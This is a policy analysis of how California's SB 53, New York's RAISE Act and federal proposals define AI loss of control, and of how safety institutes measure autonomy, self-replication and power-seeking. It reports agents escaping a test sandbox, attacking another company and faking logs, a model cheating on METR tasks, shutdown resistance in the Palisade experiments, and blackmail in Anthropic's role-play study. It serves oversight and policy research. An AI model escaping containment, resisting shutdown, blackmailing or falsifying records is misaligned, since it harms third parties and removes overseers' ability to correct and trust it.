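The incident rules also cover internal use, but they may not cover a model early in training. The statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model partway through training may not have reached that figure, even though its developer already counts as a frontier developer.

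### How the definitions narrowed in 2025

The drafters added the conditions on harm late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis with the same title for a hearing on 16 July, describes a much wider reporting duty.

| Provision | Bill as amended on 8 July | Bill as amended on 5 September, and as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
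| Evading control | A "dangerous capability", meaning the capacity to do it | Something the model does in the incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Carrying one out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Reportable access to model weights | Any unauthorised access | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Reportable loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
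| Reportable deception | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The committee's September analysis lists two of these changes among those made "to address opposition concerns". One folded "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", and the other limited some kinds of incident to cases that result in harm.

The first change made the enacted definition describe conduct, whereas the July text covered what a model had the capacity to do. Whether a model is likely to engage in that conduct depends on its propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. A large developer's thresholds still have to concern capabilities, so the definition now covers more than the thresholds do.

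Limiting incidents to actual harm had a bigger effect. Under the July wording, an agent that broke into another company and left it with a repair bill would probably have been reportable. The committee also added the 24-hour deadline in July. An early warning made sense then, because stolen weights or a deceptive model could be a critical safety incident without hurting anyone. The later amendments kept the deadline but removed most of the situations in which a report could come before an injury.

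Legislators had reason to narrow the bill, because the July wording set no minimum for property damage. A developer might have had to report to the state that a model had deleted one customer's files against instructions. But legislators could have set a dollar minimum instead of dropping property damage altogether. The injury condition works against the law's purpose. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and a rule that requires reports only after an injury will generate very little evidence until serious harm has occurred.

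SB 53 as enacted also dropped a provision from the July amendments that would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. It was the only provision that tied "control" to something a company can test. SB 1047, the stricter predecessor that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have that shutdown ability. SB 53 does not require this either.

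LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, and the final vote eight days later, on 13 September. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Summaries of the bill could also mislead. For example, a press release on the California Senate website lists "loss of model control" as a reportable incident without mentioning injury.

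The law's yearly review will not correct any of this, because it covers only the definitions that determine whom the law regulates.

### The law in its first year

SB 53's first public test was the Hugging Face hack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the Office added that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

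Snow was right about the loss-of-control test, since nobody was hurt. The deception test is less clear. Snow gave his view before METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation with Redwood Research later in August. According to Mission Local, the investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That sounds like a deceptive technique against a developer's monitoring, but whether it showed materially increased catastrophic risk remains open.

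Some coverage attributes the result to the wrong clause. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception test, and only when an evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. If one of them had injured someone, the evaluation would not have excused OpenAI from reporting it.

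Nobody outside the government can yet count the reports developers have filed. The Office must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She was describing a lack of information, which doesn't show that companies are breaking the law. Members of the public, including companies attacked by an AI agent, can also report incidents to the Office, but it does not have to review those reports.

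The published frameworks are easier to check. SB 53 requires large developers to follow them, so the terms a company chooses can become the standard it has to meet. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 that covers sabotage and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Thresholds can also affect work inside a company. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a threshold for autonomous cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026).

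But developers can rewrite these documents, and if they make a material change, they only have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain limits.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 depended on OpenAI's use of the word "autonomy". In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The allegation concerned a company's duty to follow its own framework and did not involve an incident.

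OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model had not shown that ability.

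Both readings may have been honest, but the timing is a problem for OpenAI because it published the clarification alongside the release that the clarification excused. If the clarification was a change to the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and justify the change. A company can defend a false statement about its compliance by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such defence for failing to comply with the framework, so an ambiguous promise is risky for the company that wrote it.

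OpenAI's reading also makes a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which is difficult to measure. Whether a model has it depends on the length of the tasks, the tools available and the success rate the tester requires. A developer that uses the term as a condition should state all three in its framework. It also needs to repeat the assessment for every model, because a judgement made about a coding model in February could easily be wrong for its successor in July.

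### Proposed changes in California

Newsom's order of 18 September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), addresses the reporting gap. It calls for recommendations on widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones at large frontier developers. The order does not define loss of control either. Its examples help with events like the Hugging Face hack, but they give no rule for deciding whether a different kind of event counts.

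The order also included a question about requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it works. This would help clarify the law, because a company's failure to demonstrate that it can shut a model down would be evidence that it lacks control, even if nobody had been hurt.

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says they would expand incident reporting, require verified protocols for shutting models down, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state cap "recursive self-improvement", where a model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports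 that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. The 2025 definitions apply until the legislature acts.

More reports alone would not be enough. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably lead to independent investigation either, and that the public has learned of recent incidents mainly through outside research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators.

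### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally took a different approach. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 counted several kinds of event as safety incidents if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. One was a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested. Under that wording, a model's escape from a test could have been reportable even if nobody was hurt, but an agent that merely put files in the wrong folder would not have been. SB 53 applies a similar risk standard only to deception.

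Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely adopts SB 53's definitions, including the injury condition for loss of control. Developers will therefore have to report the same incidents in both states, but New York gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days.

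In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that does define a "loss-of-control scenario". An AI system meets the definition if it does any one of these things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
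- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Only the last item in the bill's list mentions harm. Under the first item, a chatbot that answers in English when told to use French counts as a loss-of-control scenario, and nearly every model on the market would meet that standard at some point each day. The item on subverting oversight or shutdown would make a good definition by itself. If the full list triggered a reporting duty, it would overwhelm an agency with trivial cases, whereas SB 53's injury condition leaves serious ones unreported. Congress has not passed the bill.

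### Federal policy and pre-emption

Federal policy has mostly relied on voluntary measures, including the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The government has also opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Neither a voluntary accord nor an executive order can override a state statute by itself, which would normally take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

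The White House has asked for more disclosure than California does. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53's loss-of-control test did not require a report, though Anthropic told the government anyway. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

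Federal wording of this kind could take effect in California without new legislation. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to do so. A federal standard that covered escapes without injury and otherwise matched California's could qualify as stricter. A developer that chose to follow it would have to report those escapes, even though California's own definition leaves them out.

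## Testing for autonomy: what the safety institutes measure

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project depended on whether a model had "long-range autonomy", which someone would have to measure. Government AI safety institutes and the nonprofit METR test for autonomy, but they measure only one of at least five things the word means in official texts. A result for one meaning may be irrelevant to the others.

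### Five meanings of "autonomy"

SB 53 describes an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same phrase to define an AI system. All AI has some autonomy in this sense, so the presence of autonomy is no cause for concern.

The EU Code of Practice uses "autonomy" to mean both what a model can do alone and how much the company running it lets it do alone.

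The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured autonomy as a setting rather than a skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, sorted more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools into five "autonomy levels", based on what each interface let a model do. It found that new interfaces increasingly allowed actions such as transferring assets. In this sense, a weak model connected to a top-level interface has a lot of autonomy even if it has very little skill at working on its own.

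The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* uses "human autonomy" to mean people's capacity for self-rule. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard for AI terminology, defines autonomy most strictly. Under it, a system is autonomous only if it can change its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight, so a coding agent that works for days on an assigned job is merely automated. According to California, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still trying to complete their assigned tasks, so they had not changed their goal, although attacking another company was clearly outside their intended use.

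| Meaning | Where it appears | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of all AI systems | SB 53, the AI Act | No need, since every system has it |
| A skill: completing work without human help | EU Code's list of capabilities, AISI's "autonomy skills" | Give the model tasks and count successes |
| A setting: how much people let the model do alone | EU Code's list of affordances, AISI's "autonomy levels" | Inspect permissions, tools and approval steps |
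| People's self-rule | 2026 *International AI Safety Report* | Study the people who use AI |
| Freedom to change its own goal or domain of use | ISO/IEC 22989 | Watch for changes that nobody authorised |

Giving a model tasks and scoring the results can measure only its skill. A test might happen to reveal a model changing its goal, but not seeing this in a few hundred runs would be weak evidence that it never happens.

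Some official uses fit none of these meanings exactly. The House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, who spoke in October 2025 of "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The threat he described is evasion, which a high degree of autonomy does not necessarily involve.

### What the UK institute tests

AISI names "risks from autonomous systems" in its research agenda as one of the most serious emerging risks from AI. Its working definition of "autonomy skills" is narrower, covering the extent to which AI systems can autonomously carry out simplified versions of self-replication and AI research and development. The tests also include precursor skills, which a model would need before it could do anything hazardous.

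AISI has a separate heading for loss of control, which covers capabilities that could help AI systems evade human control. Self-replication is its main example there as well, so someone collecting evidence from AISI's work could easily count the same result twice, once as autonomy and once as loss of control.

The self-replication tests come from a benchmark called RepliBench, which divides self-replication into stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. In one task, the model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider. The trend that AISI published covers 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI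 did not name the models in this comparison.

The models were best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and to keep their access to it, the stages that would make an escaped model hard to remove.

AISI defines self-replication as models creating copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", but RepliBench tests whether models can perform the necessary skills when asked. The 60% figure therefore measures capability, and an evaluator who interpreted it using that definition would overstate what the models did. AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

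AISI grouped ordinary software tasks by how long experts thought a human expert would need. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed tasks of an hour or more, but by mid-2025 the best models succeeded over 40% of the time. In cybersecurity, the length of tasks that models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, and AISI estimated that it was doubling at least every eight months.

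The study covered models released up to October 2025, so its results are now out of date. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That reassurance is also out of date, because seven months later OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company.

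AISI's newer cybersecurity tests are closer to that event. Its "cyber ranges" are small simulated company networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. In May 2026, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI described the results as further evidence of "cyber autonomy", so it now uses "autonomy" to cover more than the two activities in its definition.

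### The American centre and the joint tests

The founding mandate of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did not include autonomy as a category. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025, it asked CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That September, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in areas including software engineering and cybersecurity, which overlap heavily with what AISI calls autonomy skills.

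The same evaluation tested "agent hijacking", where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. CAISI treated this as a security problem. The result is arguably also evidence about loss of control as the EU Code defines it, because the user of a hijacked agent can no longer reliably direct it. A regulator who searched CAISI's work for "autonomy" or "loss of control" would miss this result.

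In 2025, the international network of safety institutes jointly tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, partly to compare the institutes' methods. The exercise did not test self-replication, the skill that AISI associates most closely with loss of control, so it provides no shared international measure of that skill. In May 2026, AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to work together on best practices in evaluation and to share research findings.

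### The Singapore Consensus

Staff from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes contributed to a wider statement on what testers should study, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It presents the conclusions of a conference in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The document is a research agenda and places no duties on anyone.

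The Consensus defines loss of control as scenarios where advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report* used this test in its January 2025 edition but had replaced it five months before the Consensus came out. The Consensus also counts passively ceding control, which the Report had moved to a footnote. The two documents settled on different definitions even though the experts behind them overlapped. Yoshua Bengio helped steer the Consensus, and Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the Report, contributed to it.

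Casper and Mindermann's list of capabilities that could undermine control is more useful to testers than the Report's 2026 table. It includes cyberattacks and AI research, which the table left out, as well as earning or seizing money and computing resources without human help. That last capability is the closest on the list to power-seeking, and it is specific enough to test.

They judged current capabilities insufficient for a full loss of control, and called assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They regarded tests of replication and resistance to shutdown as early evidence about component capabilities. Although these components can be measured now, predicting their combined effect still relies on judgement.

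### How to read a time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of autonomy as a skill is the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR developed the measure, and AISI has adopted it for its cybersecurity tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation.

METR first hires professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times, looks for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is:

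P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the probability is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 137 minutes. If we set β to 1 for simplicity, the curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at 80% of tasks that take a human 34 minutes, and at 20% of tasks that take about nine hours. A company that needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time should therefore not plan around the 137-minute figure.

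The 50% success rate also averages very uneven results. On tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If copying a model's weights to a new server is among the tasks it always completes, the time horizon understates the risk from that skill.

A horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

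The human comparison also needs care. METR's professionals average about five years of relevant experience but are new to each task, so an employee who already knew the code would often be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most real jobs lack, and METR found that agents do worse when the work is messier.

A horizon therefore cannot conclusively show whether a model has long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense. It is still evidence, since an agent that fails at every long task is unlikely to manage a long campaign. But a developer can only find out how long an agent can keep working by letting it run and observing it.

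### The figures from 2026

At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

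The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Since May, METR has marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

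In June, METR could not produce a usable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at all, because the model cheated. Metavert reports the three results it calculated:

- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure;
- about 71 hours if those runs are left out;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The first rule, which scores a run as a failure if the model gets around the restrictions, is sensible for most purposes because the model has not done the work. In tests for loss of control, though, it can hide what an assessor wants to know. A model that finds an unguarded route to the answers gets a lower horizon, even though it has shown some skill at getting past restrictions. An evaluator should report such runs separately.

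METR added harder tasks to the suite in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take humans far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

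Other results from this autumn fit the same pattern. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic could edit METR's text, but METR signed off on the final version. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

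*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a strong argument against using time horizons to predict which jobs AI can take over. It is weaker as reassurance about loss of control, because several of the relevant skills produce results that can be checked, such as whether a stolen password works or a copied model runs. Staying hidden for months afterwards probably takes more of the judgement that models still lack.

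Two reanalyses are relevant to setting thresholds based on time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The rate of doubling changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

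The EU Code requires signatories to set measurable capability tiers, which could be defined by time horizon. But with an error of that size, a measured horizon of 8 hours could correspond to a true horizon of anywhere from about 3.5 to 18 hours. A single measured horizon is therefore too imprecise to serve as a legal line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, unless the developer sets the tier well below the level that worries it. The trend is still good evidence that a developer should test again soon.

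### Three choices that change a result

A tester first has to decide whether to test parts of a task or the whole task. RepliBench mostly tests parts, which shows where a model gets stuck. But the average success rate across the parts is misleading if read as the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose self-replication has four stages and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time, independently of the others. It completes all four only 13% of the time. But if it can start again after each failure without anyone noticing, it has about a 75% chance of completing all four at least once in ten attempts.

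Testing the whole chain avoids this arithmetic but can hide progress, because a model that improves at three stages but still fails at the fourth keeps scoring zero. The chain may also start later than its name suggests. In AISI's cyber ranges, the model starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending the network. A company with a security team therefore can't use the 6 successes in 10 to estimate how likely a model is to get in or go unnoticed.

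Simulated services are safer to test on than real ones, but AISI cautions that success on its simplified tasks does not guarantee success in a real setting. A simulated bank may lack the fraud checks that would stop a model at a real one, in which case the test overstates the danger. A test can also understate the danger, because a simulation contains only the openings its designers thought of. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw that was not part of the exercise.

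Testing on real services removes some of that guesswork but puts outsiders at risk, as when Anthropic's model submitted visa applications. Real services also change from week to week, so one laboratory may be unable to repeat another's results. A copy of real software on an isolated network is a reasonable compromise for most skills, provided that testers check the isolation as carefully as they check the model.

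The amount of help a model receives may matter most. Evaluators usually connect it to a "scaffold", software that gives it tools and breaks its work into steps. AISI found that, on a standard software benchmark in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised success rates by almost 40% over a basic setup. A tester who uses a poor scaffold, a small computing budget or a model that refuses the request will underestimate what a determined user could achieve. Too much help leads testers to overestimate what the model can do alone. If the tester supplies the credentials and a plan, success shows that the model can follow the plan but is little evidence that it could have succeeded without that help.

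Casper and Mindermann treat any measured capability as specific to the model, scaffold, environment, task and budget used in the test. A test report that omits any of these five is hard to compare with others, and a compliance lead should ask for the missing information before relying on the score.

### What success and failure show

A model that passes a self-replication test has a capability that the EU Code lists as a source of loss of control. But it has not escaped control, because it did what the tester asked and the tester could stop it. AISI says that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world or would try to. Of the Report's three conditions, the test covers only capability.

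A model's success on a test is enough to justify action under a capability-based rule. The Code's tiers and the thresholds that SB 53 requires of large developers both work this way. A developer does not have to show that a model would try to copy itself before restricting its access to cloud accounts.

Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked a good scaffold or enough time, or may have underperformed deliberately. AISI confirmed that models can underperform subtly when told to, but found no sign of them doing it unprompted in more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests. Casper and Mindermann treat the worst behaviour testers find as a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and consider current tests insufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

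A model's failure is most informative when the tester has made success as easy as possible, with good tools, a large budget and a version of the model trained not to refuse. If the model still cannot complete an early stage of the task, the developer has decent grounds to say that it is not close to completing the whole task with current tools. That conclusion becomes less certain whenever someone releases a better scaffold, and it does not apply to the next model.

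None of these tests covers passive loss of control. A benefits agency can come to depend on a model that fails every task in RepliBench if the agency's staff lose the ability to process claims without it. To test for this dependence, an assessor would have to switch the model off for a week and see whether the staff could still process claims.

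## Judging evidence of power-seeking

Tests such as RepliBench measure capability, but power-seeking is a propensity, so evidence for it has to come from what a model does without being asked or despite being told not to. Researchers have run many experiments on such behavior. The official texts that name power-seeking do not define it, so an assessor first has to decide what to look for in these experiments.

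### How official texts word it

In the EU Code, Samwald and colleagues name "power-seeking behaviour" as a possible source of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* discussed the theorems on power-seeking in its January 2025 edition but not in the 2026 one. SB 53 does not use the term.

China's wording is more dramatic. The *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, does not rule out that AI could acquire external resources, reproduce itself, become self-aware and "seek external power", and so compete with humans for control. This translation appears in China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024).

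The Chinese government drafted version 2.0 of the framework with research organisations and leading companies and released it on 15 September 2025, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control in the new version. It also seems to keep the phrase about power. China Daily quotes a passage from the framework that lists the same four behaviours, including "seeking external power", but is worded differently from the 2024 text and refers to unexpected "leaps" in intelligence.

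Since resources and reproduction are separate items in that list, "external power" presumably means something more, perhaps authority over people or infrastructure. Self-awareness fits poorly with the other three. An agent can have reason to gather resources without being self-aware, and a test of whether it gathers those resources gives no information about its self-awareness.

Researchers define power-seeking and related terms inconsistently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses "power-seeking" for the behaviours that instrumental convergence predicts, such as acquiring resources and resisting interference. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) uses "resource acquisition" for a model that collaboratively asks the user for more information, data or resources. By that definition, a chatbot that asks for a missing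 spreadsheet is acquiring resources. An assessor should check what the researchers counted before relying on a label in a results table.

The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, is more helpful on the quality of tests. It requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A company can show internal validity by, for example, controlling for other explanations and re-running a test with stronger and weaker prompts. External validity means that the results are a fair proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test, and a company can support it by documenting how the test differs from the real world. These requirements don't define power-seeking, but they rule out much of the weak evidence for it.

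### Shutdown and ambiguous instructions

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

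Ambiguous instructions are a simpler explanation for the high figures than a survival drive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt an earlier version of Palisade's test and varied the instructions, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
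| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| No shutdown request until the maths task is finished | 100% |

The 7% figure makes the model look worse than it was because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the answers early. The clarified instructions also ended resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

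Google DeepMind's team concluded that the user had given the model two conflicting instructions without ranking them. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply at once, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One commenter on the post compared the test to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player could reasonably suspect that getting the key anyway is the real challenge.

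A model with a survival drive should have resisted more when it learned that it would be wiped, and Gemini never did. This is good evidence against a strong survival drive, but it is weaker than it looks, because a model that recognised the test as artificial would have had little reason to believe the threat. Palisade's researchers do not claim to have found a survival drive either, and they too attribute the resistance mainly to the models' pursuit of the task.

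### Narrow and general instrumental convergence

One commenter on the post argued that instrumental convergence predicts Google DeepMind's result. On this view, the model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and it complies only when a clear instruction outweighs that reason. Developers can write such an instruction for shutdown, but they cannot foresee every other harmful behaviour that would help a model with its task.

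A defender of the post replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown in order to complete the task it has just been given. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The narrow kind is enough to explain the results, so the experiment adds no evidence for the general kind.

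The commenter thought the distinction mattered little for safety, since a model that concluded anew in each session that staying on was useful would be about as dangerous as one with a permanent drive to stay on. The remaining disagreement was about whether developers can control what a model pursues in each session. If a prompt instruction that ranks shutdown above everything else keeps working as models improve, a drive that arises only within a session is manageable. Google DeepMind's team did not claim that its instructions would work in other settings, and found that Palisade's versions of them worked less well.

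The distinction matters more for judging power-seeking than for judging loss of control. Under the EU Code, people who cannot reliably shut a model down have lost control of it, even if its only goal is to finish some maths problems.

Thorstad gives four reasons why Palisade's results do not show that it would be hard to shut down an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe:

- Nothing harmful was at stake in the test.
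- It was a single study of a single task.
- Once the researchers had asked for compliance, the problem lay mostly with one model out of thirteen.
- Google DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the resistance.

Thorstad's first two points are sound. The fourth is weaker than he suggests, because Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini but not Grok 4, the model that resisted most. The third is little help to a regulator assessing Grok 4, because it relies on an average of thirteen models and regulators assess one model at a time.

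### Blackmail and role play

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models in fictional companies. In its best-known scenario, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 had access to emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written by government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is the most thorough criticism of such experiments. It compares research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts lost credibility when Herb Terrace reviewed videos of his own experiment and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

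Summerfield and colleagues object that AI researchers rely on anecdotes, often omit control conditions, do not specify in advance what would count as scheming, and describe the results in language that implies models have beliefs and desires. They point out that Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of meeting its goal. The experiment therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but not how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. It also does not show that they have a desire to blackmail, because a model can play a role without having the character's desires.

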